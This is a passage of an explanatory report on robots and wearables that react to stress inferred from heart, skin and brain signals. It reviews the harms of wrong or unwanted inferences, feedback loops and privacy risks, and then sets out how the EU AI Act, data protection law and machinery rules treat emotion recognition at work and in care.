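The standing worker in the earlier example would trigger about 260 alarms in an eight-hour shift, roughly 130 with a response and 130 without. The software has to let the effect of one response wear off before giving the next. The researchers would still need many workers to find out whether the result holds for people in general. They couldn't ask for a stress rating 260 times a day, but they could measure errors and packing time throughout and ask for a rating after a few randomly chosen alarms. They could continue for several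 weeks to see whether any benefit lasts.

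## Harms when a machine acts on a wrong or unwanted inference

A trial may show that an adaptive robot arm lowers average stress but miss harm to particular workers. The arm may startle some of them or reveal something they would rather keep private. Some of these harms have occurred in practice or in experiments, while others are so far supported only by argument.

### Movements that nobody expected

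Unexpected movement can cause accidents even when no body sensor is involved. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes people working with two similar robot arms who recorded the movements of one and accidentally played them back on the other. The second arm stood in a different space and moved in a way nobody had predicted. People exchanged glances and made worried noises before someone pressed the emergency button.

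In *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026) surprised eighty students by sometimes making a robot arm stop, give confusing information or move the wrong way while the students used it to build block towers or steer a ball. Wrong movements caused the largest rise in a heart-based stress index and the largest drop in how safe the students felt. The researchers call these results preliminary and give no effect sizes.

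Slowing down can also fail to reassure people. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction*, had 48 people sort small parts beside an arm that was moving cubes. The arm always obeyed a speed limit based on its distance from the person. In half of the sessions, the software lowered that limit further when the person's heart sped up:

speed limit = distance-based limit × (1 − 0.5 × rise in heart rate / 20)

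A heart rate 10 beats a minute above the person's own baseline cut the arm's limit to 75 percent of its usual value.

The arm took 13 to 15 percent longer to move each cube, and people felt no safer. When it followed a fixed path, they felt slightly less safe, at 4.08 out of 5 compared with 4.31. That drop and a similar rise in nervousness were only just statistically significant. The researchers had expected a slower arm to feel safer, so the result counts against using the heart signal in this way. They suggest that people became nervous because the arm stopped more often. Under the formula, heart rate alone would stop the arm only at 40 beats per minute above baseline. Any extra stops probably came from the distance rule, because a slower arm stays in the person's way for longer.

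One safeguard is to let people decide how a robot may approach them. In *SRL Proxemics*, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 18 people with two robot arms worn on the back and controlled by a hidden operator. Skin conductance responses were strongest as an arm approached. The median response was 0.25 standard deviations above average when the arm followed the wearer's own rules, compared with 0.85 under a fixed programme. The rules could change the arm's path and timing as well as give the wearer a say, so the experiment can't show which of these reduced the responses.

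Many wearers wanted the arm to pause before entering a sensitive area, but one said that very slow movement made them nervous. Similarly, one participant in Hostettler and colleagues' Lego experiment liked the non-adaptive robot for its constant speed and path. Designers should therefore offer a fixed pace as an option.

### When the response causes the next alarm

A robot's response can itself raise the signal that triggered it. Tusseyeva and colleagues describe an earlier mobile robot that came closer to offer help when its software detected anxiety. Here is how such a robot could make things worse, using invented numbers:

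1. A worker lifts a heavy box, and their heart rate rises to 10 beats above baseline.
2. The software classifies the rise as distress, and the robot approaches.
3. Without the robot, the rise would have faded to 6 beats by the next check. The approach startles the worker and adds another 6, making 12.
4. The software registers more distress, and the robot comes closer still.
5. At the next check the rise is 14.4 beats, and the cycle continues.

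In this example,

next rise = (0.6 + 0.6) × current rise

The first 0.6 is the share of the rise that remains after natural recovery, and the second 0.6 is the robot's effect. The rise grows with each pass through the loop whenever the two add up to more than 1.

The table compares this loop with two versions that each add a safeguard, either a cap or a delay. The cap limits the robot's speed and closeness so that each approach adds at most 3 beats. The delay makes the robot skip two checks after each approach. In all three versions, the robot responds only to a rise of at least 5 beats.

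| Check | No safeguard | Cap | Delay after each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 7.8 | 2.6 |

The cap stops the rise in the worker's heart rate from growing, but the rise settles at 7.5 beats per minute and the robot keeps approaching. The delay, which a designer can combine with the cap, breaks the loop by giving the worker's heart time to recover.

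A deliberate pause after acting differs from a lag in the measurement, which can make a feedback loop less stable. *On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control* (2025) examines a robot that people guide by hand. Lag combined with a strong response made the force between person and robot oscillate about 30 times a second. The oscillation did not occur when the robot's simulated mass and damping were three times as high. Loops based on heart rate are far slower, but lag can make them less stable too.

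An arm that slows down for a stressed person may also get stuck in a cycle in which the person relaxes, the arm speeds up, and the person becomes tense again. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a robot that stiffens to push harder when something blocks it. The robot could stall again if it lost the extra stiffness as soon as it moved, so the software maintains it for a while.

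In *Calmables*, Zitz, Inoue and colleagues (2026) built several such protections into earpieces that warm the ear when heart rate rises. For a wearer with a resting heart rate of 70 beats a minute and a standard deviation of 2, warming would start above 76 and stop below 71.2. Each change requires three consecutive readings. The earpieces also have a power limit and switch off if they reach 50 °C or lose their connection. The researchers haven't compared this design with one that lacks the protections.

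The runaway loop is still a prediction, but Zhou and colleagues found that an approaching arm raised skin conductance, which supports one link in the loop. Tests with recorded signals, such as one Ding and colleagues describe, can't reveal the loop because a recording doesn't react to the robot.

Milder problems have appeared in live systems. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026) reviewed 27 closed-loop systems, most of which switched between only two levels. One system that adjusted task difficulty left people with more negative feelings, and the reviewers suspect abrupt switching was the cause. Smaller steps may help. In pilot tests for *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures*, players of an adaptive Tetris preferred small speed changes with no on-screen notice. A robot arm can also adjust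 in small steps, but people within its reach need to be notified of the changes.

### The wrong worker and the bystander

Suppose two packers share a robot arm, and one wears the chest strap while the camera follows the other. When the wearer becomes stressed, the arm slows down near their colleague and keeps its usual speed near the wearer. Scheibl and colleagues acknowledge that their software can't yet match sensors to people in a group, so the harm to a second worker is a reasoned prediction. The playback accident shows the same kind of error with two robots, where people sent data from one to the other.

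A sensible safeguard is to keep comparing the strap's accelerometer readings with the movements of the person on camera. If they stop matching, the arm should return to its default pace. This would catch a swapped strap, but perhaps not while both people are making the same movement. It would need testing with people who swap places, cross paths and move in unison.

Bystanders may be affected without wearing any sensor. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (Gupta, Shin and colleagues, 2024) found that meeting four-legged robots raised people's stress, and that several robots raised it more than one did. The experiment shows only that a passing robot can be stressful, because the robots weren't responding to someone else's body signals. A robot hurrying towards a false medical alert would cause more such encounters.

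The distance rule in Tusseyeva and colleagues' experiment can protect bystanders from collisions if the system applies it to everyone nearby. It assumes that a person may move towards the arm at 2 metres a second, that the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and that the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With speed *v* in metres a second and distance in metres, the arm must satisfy

2(0.1 + v/5) + 0.1v + v²/10 + 0.004 ≤ distance

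The first term is how far the person could travel before the arm stops. The next two are how far the arm travels, and the last allows for measurement error. The arm's speed limit is 1.27 metres a second when the person is a metre away and 0.53 at half a metre. Within about 20 centimetres, the arm must stay still.

If its assumptions hold, the rule prevents the moving arm from hitting anyone. But the cameras in this experiment tracked markers on one person's suit, so the system would not have detected a visitor without markers. A shared workshop needs sensors that detect anyone who walks in.

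### People whose bodies respond differently

Beta blockers, a common heart medication, limit how much the heart speeds up. Suppose the same fright raises one worker's heart rate by 20 beats per minute and that of a colleague on beta blockers by 6. Under the heart-rate formula, the arm's limit would fall to 50 percent of its usual value for the first worker but only to 85 percent for the second. A personal baseline corrects for a different resting rate but not for a smaller response.

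Age can cause the opposite error. Heart rate variability tends to fall as people get older, so software with a threshold based on students' data might classify a calm older worker as overloaded. Some autistic people rock or flap their hands to calm themselves, which a movement-based detector might count as agitation. These are predictions based on how the signals work. Tusseyeva and colleagues tested only healthy people aged 18 to 38, so their results can't show how large the differences would be.

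*Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* reports that five of ten workers flinched as a robot moved to its closest position, yet none showed signs of fear or discomfort towards the arm. Five showed signs of joy when they first used it. A program that treated every flinch as fear would have withdrawn a robot that these workers seemed to like.

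Even a system that is equally accurate for everyone may not benefit everyone equally. Kulkarni and Kuber describe a system that detected the right brain state and delivered stimulation at the right time, but worsened memory in people whose memory was already good.

Designers can train the system on the person's own data, or on labels from someone qualified to judge their reactions. The basketball robot that learned from a therapist's judgements of autistic children offers some support for this. Every user also needs a control that doesn't depend on their body signals. In the drilling experiment, hand gestures made up for a weak EEG decoder. People who can't make these gestures would need another control, such as a switch or an eye movement.

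### Feedback that changes the feeling

People partly work out what they feel from what they believe their body is doing. In 1966, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed men pictures of women while playing sounds that the men thought were their own heartbeats. The men rated pictures as more attractive when the false heartbeat had changed. A watch that wrongly reports stress could lead its wearer to mistake ordinary restlessness for anxiety.

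False feedback can also be intentional. Zitz and colleagues cite EmotionCheck, a 2016 device that used false feedback to help people regulate their emotions. Kulkarni and Kuber describe an experiment in which all 24 participants received fake brain feedback and still improved. They count this as evidence that fake feedback works as well as real feedback, but the experiment had no real-feedback group for comparison.

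A wrong message can also spoil later training data. If the watch displays "stressed" before wearers report how they feel, some may agree because of the display. A model trained on those reports will learn to repeat the mistake. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the reports before they show the estimate.

The safer display gives the measurement, such as "heart rate 12 above your resting average", without naming an emotion. Zitz and colleagues use a similar display, which shows heart rate, the baseline and the trigger point, and they say that the system does not reliably detect stress. They haven't tested whether people still take a high reading as a sign of stress. A trial could show people the same false reading with and without the word "stress" and compare how they then rate their feelings.

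### Trust after an expressive robot's mistakes

Some robots respond to emotion with expressions of their own. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), 50 men talked face to face with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper spoke the same words to everyone, but it made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half the men and stayed still with the rest. A hidden person controlled the robot in both conditions.

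Each man had two conversations with the robot Pepper without errors, then one in which it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. In each conversation, he chose survival items for a desert island and ranked paintings, and could change his mind after hearing Pepper's opinion. The researchers used fNIRS to measure blood oxygenation at the front of the brain. They also measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva, reported trust, and how often the men adopted Pepper's suggestions.

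Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* found that errors reduced trust in both versions of the robot, and that the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half. Errors by the expressive version also produced more activity in brain regions that people use to reason about others. Men with higher oxytocin during those errors trusted the robot less and followed its advice less often. The paper interprets the hormone as a sign of wariness.

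Accounts of the study differ on whether the robot's expressiveness worsened the loss of trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in the general-audience article *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, say that errors damaged trust in both versions of the robot and that expressiveness changed how the brain handled the errors. The safest conclusion is that errors reduce trust whether or not the robot is expressive.

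In the main design, the errors always came last, so boredom or tiredness could have contributed. A further analysis with a varied order only weakly supported the hormone pattern, and the link between oxytocin and trust is a correlation. The errors were conversational mistakes, not misread emotions. A robot that consoles someone who isn't sad might cause a similar reaction, but this experiment didn't test that.

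Explaining a mistake can repair trust. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a virtual human or robot partner led people into danger. When it explained that it had failed to detect the threat, people again saw it as able, well-meaning and honest. When it explained that it had chosen the faster route despite the risk, only its perceived ability recovered. Biton and colleagues also found that clear sounds and visual signals helped restore trust after faults. But the explanation must be true, or the machine could regain trust by presenting a deliberate choice as an error.

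### When the inference is right

An accurate estimate can harm someone who didn't want to share it. If an arm slows whenever a packer's heart rate rises, a supervisor can see it slow without opening the data. A remotely controlled robot's movement can also reveal information about its operator. In a small preliminary test reported in *Inferring Operator Emotions from a Motion-Controlled Robotic Arm* (2025), an operator drew letters on a whiteboard through a robotic arm, which moved more abruptly when the operator was joyful or annoyed than when they felt neutral. The paper also cites evidence that a robot can reproduce movement habits that identify its operator. Removing the operator's heart sensor would not stop the robot's movement from revealing this information.

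Raw body signals contain information beyond the state a designer wants to infer. An ECG can reveal an irregular heartbeat, and weeks of resting heart rate may show an illness, a pregnancy or a change of medication. The shape of an ECG also differs enough between people to help identify them, so removing the name from a file doesn't make it anonymous.

Deleting unnecessary detail reduces the risk. Simon and Chetouani's stress model needed only four readings a second, too few to show the full shape of each heartbeat. Even the reduced signal may still identify people, so developers should test whether the remaining data reveals anyone's identity or health conditions. Processing the data on the device also helps, provided the device sends out only the command the robot needs.

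At work, people may feel unable to refuse a sensor even when the consent form says they can. They may hide discomfort, breathe slowly to improve a score, or avoid breaks that would be recorded. These pressures are plausible, but laboratory studies provide little evidence about them because the volunteers have no job at stake. An employer can reduce the pressure by letting workers switch the sensor off without losing pay or having to work at an unreasonable pace, and by keeping individual estimates from managers. A worker representative could check that the choice is real by comparing targets and discipline for workers who use the sensor and workers who don't.

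A company could also use a correct estimate to pick the moment when someone is easiest to persuade. An app might wait until its user is tired or upset before suggesting a purchase. The Pepper experiment did not test this, but it shows that people change decisions on a robot's advice. The safeguard is to keep state estimates out of advertising, sales and negotiation software. Auditors can test whether a company has done so by feeding the system different simulated states and checking whether its offers change.

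### Distress that a machine ignores

Refusing to sense anything also has drawbacks, because some people can't speak or press a button, and others find it hard to say how they feel. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes a University of Ottawa system that uses heart rate variability, tone of voice and written text to offer support before a person asks. Some people also want a robot to react to their bodies. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, six of the 18 participants suggested that the robot arms should retreat when the wearer suddenly became tense.

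Body sensors can miss severe distress. Argasiński (2026), in *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*, placed 20 people in a virtual-reality bus crash where they had to help the injured. They faced six upsetting events based on the experiences of paramedics and firefighters. All six made people feel much worse, by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations, and a victim's miscarriage had the strongest effect. Yet people didn't report higher arousal, and their skin and heart signals changed only for the most startling events. A robot that relied on those signals could have treated many of these people as calm.

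The participants were already busy with an emergency, which may have hidden smaller changes in their bodies. The statistical test also ruled out only a change in reported arousal larger than about two thirds of a standard deviation. Even so, participants' own ratings of six emotions were more informative. A simple classifier using them identified the event 35 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by guessing.

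A machine that offers support should respond to any direct request for help, even when its sensors suggest that the person is calm. For someone who can't make a request, a carer can list the signs of distress that this person shows and visit at set times to check for them. The sensor can prompt extra visits, but planned visits should always go ahead, even when it detects no distress. To find out whether the sensor is worth having, the care team can count how often carers find the person in distress on the extra visits, and how often they discover on planned visits that the sensor has missed distress.

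## What the law allows and requires

Whether a company may sell or use a machine that reacts to stress depends mainly on where people will use it and which state it infers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has some of the most detailed rules. To classify a system under the Act, a builder can ask whether it counts as emotion recognition, whether the Act bans that use, whether the system is high-risk, and whom the operator must inform.

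### Does it count as emotion recognition?

The Act applies only to AI systems. Programs that follow rules written by people generally fall outside it, so the box-packing arm with its fixed 20-millisecond threshold may not be covered. The Act does cover a random forest trained on labelled heartbeats. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and this exemption probably includes many laboratory robots.

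An emotion recognition system is an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The data doesn't have to identify the person. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count heartbeats, ECG and EEG as biometric, along with voice, gait and typing rhythm. Software that infers mood only from the words of an email is outside the definition.

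The Act's definition of emotion recognition also excludes pain and fatigue, because the Act treats them as physical states. It excludes the mere detection of a visible expression too, so a camera can count smiles without recognising emotion, but software that infers from a smile that someone is happy falls within the definition.

The Act does not list stress among its examples of emotions or physical states, but the Commission treats it as covered. Its guidelines rule out general monitoring of stress levels at work.

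The law is less clear about cognitive load, because neither the Act nor the Commission's discussion of the ban mentions it. The Commission says that employers can't use AI to measure boredom and that schools can't use emotion recognition to infer students' attention, and both are close to cognitive load. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that detect when a driver loses focus, for example through drowsiness. A builder could argue that measuring only mental effort is not emotion recognition, but in the workplace it is safer to assume that it is.

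Whether the Act bans a system depends partly on its intended purpose, which includes the supplier's claims in the manual and sales material. A supplier who uses "stress" to mean cognitive load, as some researchers do, could therefore bring a product under the ban.

The definition also mentions "intentions", so read literally, it could include a robot that uses muscle or brain activity to predict that someone is about to reach for something. The Commission's examples are of people about to fight or commit a robbery, so lawmakers may not have meant to include reaching, but the text doesn't exclude it.

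### Is the use banned?

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to sellers as well as employers and schools, even if a worker consents. The Commission interprets "workplace" to include factories, cars and temporary sites, and extends the protection to volunteers and job applicants.

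The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and using a system to detect burnout or depression among employees remains illegal. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. The employer must have an objective need, check whether a less intrusive method would work, and use the data only for that need.

The Commission gives an example relevant to the robots in this field. An employer may not measure anxiety from stress levels unless stress or a lack of concentration would pose a specific danger, as it might for someone working with dangerous machines or chemicals.

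These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the same maximum fine for the bans on sexual deepfakes that began in December 2026.

### High-risk status and the duty to inform

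Emotion recognition that the ban does not cover counts as high-risk. Under the Commission's 2026 draft, this includes a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from heart rate, even if nobody else sees the result. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before sale.

These duties have not started yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package to simplify digital law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, made the delay law.

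| Rule | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A model already lawfully on sale when the high-risk rules take effect generally does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The ban, however, also applies to models already on sale.

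Anyone who operates an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. The 2026 amendment gave some suppliers extra time to mark AI-generated content. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that this extension doesn't cover the other transparency duties.

### Three robots

A factory arm might use a trained model to slow down when a worker's heartbeat suggests stress. This system is banned if it is meant to improve comfort or working pace, because the heartbeat is biometric data, the Commission treats stress as covered by the ban, and the factory is a workplace.

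The safety exception might apply if stress would put a worker in specific danger, for example beside a press. The employer would still need to explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't be enough, such as a distance sensor, which can keep the arm from hitting someone regardless of how they feel. If the exception did apply, the employer would already have to inform the workers, and the high-risk rules would apply to the system later.

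If the same arm reacted to fatigue, it would not be an emotion recognition system, so neither the ban nor the duty to inform people about emotion recognition would apply. The builder needs evidence that the model detects fatigue, since frequent blinking can also accompany a harder task. Relabelling a stress detector as a fatigue detector wouldn't be enough. The Commission similarly warns companies against avoiding the word "emotion" by saying that a system detects an angry "attitude".

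The fatigue robot could still be high-risk under the Act's separate heading for employment, which includes AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A robot arm that only slows itself is probably not covered, but one that moves tired workers to other jobs or reports them to a manager may be.

The Act allows a care robot to infer distress from an older person's voice or heartbeat in their own home. The robot will be classed as high-risk from December 2027, and a care company that operates it must already inform the resident. A relative who uses the robot privately has no operator's duties under the Act, but the manufacturer's duties still apply.

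The home is also a workplace for a visiting nurse. The Commission puts care robots outside the ban because their main purpose isn't to assess employees, but it expects operators to take steps to avoid screening staff. The robot could, for instance, stop inferring emotions when it recognises the nurse's voice. The Act also bans AI that exploits vulnerability due to age or disability to distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way. A robot that used a resident's loneliness to sell them things could violate this second ban.

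### Data protection and employees' consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all three robots when a company handles the data. It defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, because the data must make it possible to uniquely identify someone or confirm their identity. A heart recording used only to estimate stress may not qualify. It can still be health data, which has similar protection, if it reveals something about the person's physical or mental health.

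A company that processes health data needs a general legal basis and one of a short list of special justifications. One of these is explicit consent, which people must be free to refuse. In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities considered it highly unlikely that employees could validly consent to an employer tracking health data from their wearables, because employers and employees have unequal power. An employer would usually have to rely on duties under employment law or on occupational medicine instead, and assess the risks to workers beforehand.

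According to a footnote in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, systems that use the AI Act's exceptions will also require consent under data protection law. If that is right, employers relying on the safety exception need consent that data protection authorities think workers can rarely give.

### Neural data

Several US states have extended privacy laws to neural data, but they define it differently. California includes measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but not information inferred from non-neural data. Its law covers employees and lets people limit some uses of the data. Colorado protects neural data only if a company uses or intends to use it for identification, and its law excludes people acting as employees. Montana's definition excludes the physical effects of nerve activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. Connecticut's rule, in force since July 2026,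 covers only the central nervous system.

EEG is the signal most likely to count as neural data, while heart rate and pupil size often will not. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law lets people sue companies directly, but it covers only fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, none of which a chest strap collects.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It also addresses other body data, such as eye movements, that can reveal mental states. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity and calls for explicit consent and transparency. The recommendation isn't binding, so workers can't enforce it in court unless their country makes it law.

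The EU may go further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, reports that leaked drafts of a Quality Jobs Act would stop employers from using AI on workers' brain data, except to monitor fatigue or safety.

### Robots and other machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to address the psychological stress that people may feel when sharing a space with a machine. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate their planned actions in a way operators can understand. So a manufacturer has to reduce the stress a robot causes, but a factory usually can't use AI to measure that stress in its workers. One way to satisfy both rules is to make the robot's movements predictable and test them with volunteers before sale.

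AI in a machine faces stricter requirements if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a vision system that slows or stops a robot when someone enters its cell. Comfort features are not safety components unless their failure would endanger someone. A robot arm could endanger a worker if it speeds up because its software wrongly judges the worker to be calm. Separately limiting the arm's speed based on its distance from the worker makes it easier to argue that the stress estimate is not a safety component.

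The July 2026 amendment also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply to high-risk safety components. In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules that apply by 2 August 2028. Read literally, the change might even exempt a stress detector that is a robot's safety component from the emotion ban and the duty to inform people. It would be unwise to rely on that reading before a court confirms it.

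The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It covers methods such as keeping a safe distance between a moving arm and a person, and limiting the force of any contact. The standard is voluntary, but following it helps a manufacturer show that a robot is safe.

### Drowsiness warnings in cars

In the EU, drowsiness warnings became compulsory for new types of car, van, lorry and bus in July 2022 and for all new vehicles of these kinds in July 2024. A separate distraction warning became compulsory for new types in July 2024 and for all new vehicles in July 2026.

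The drowsiness system must switch on automatically above 70 kilometres an hour. It must warn the driver at level 8 or higher on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, and it may warn at level 7. The scale runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

The law also requires the system to keep only the data it needs to work, deny third parties access, and delete the data immediately after processing. A car can therefore wake its driver without creating a record for an employer or insurer. Similar rules would suit a factory robot that senses fatigue, but the AI Act doesn't impose them.

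### Enforcement so far

Enforcement of the AI Act's bans is at an early stage. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing.

Under data protection law, a company can face a large fine for emotion recognition even where the AI Act's ban doesn't apply. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority announced a fine of 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, for Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer service calls.

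### Is the ban too strict or too weak?

One criticism is that the ban blocks useful safety systems. An employer may freely look for tiredness but must justify looking for distress, although both can make someone careless near a machine. A company that risks a fine of 7 percent of turnover might not try to use the exception. The ban on burnout detection could also stop an employer from noticing that someone needs help.

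The opposite criticism is that the exceptions are too wide. The Commission's original proposal in 2021 did not include the ban, and Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) welcomes it. But civil-rights groups, including European Digital Rights, had campaigned for a ban in all settings. Shops may still read customers' emotions to choose advertisements, as long as they don't manipulate or exploit people in ways the Act forbids. In an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Uğuz on Emotional AI Surveillance and the EU AI Act* (2026), the legal scholar Öznur Uğuz warns that such technology leaves emotions open to exploitation for profit or power.

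For emotion recognition at work, the Act requires only that the system be intended for medical or safety reasons. The strict conditions on the safety exception come mostly from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The Commission also allows emotion recognition for employees' personal training if the results don't affect their jobs, but this exception isn't in the Act.

For now, the second criticism is stronger. Stress detectors raise so many false alarms in moving people that the ban removes little proven safety benefit, and a factory can still use distance sensors, predictable robots and a button that slows the arm. But an employer can collect the same heartbeat and eye data under the name of fatigue monitoring without the duties that come with emotion recognition. If the car rules on data storage and access also covered fatigue monitoring at work, they would close much of this gap without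 banning a useful warning.
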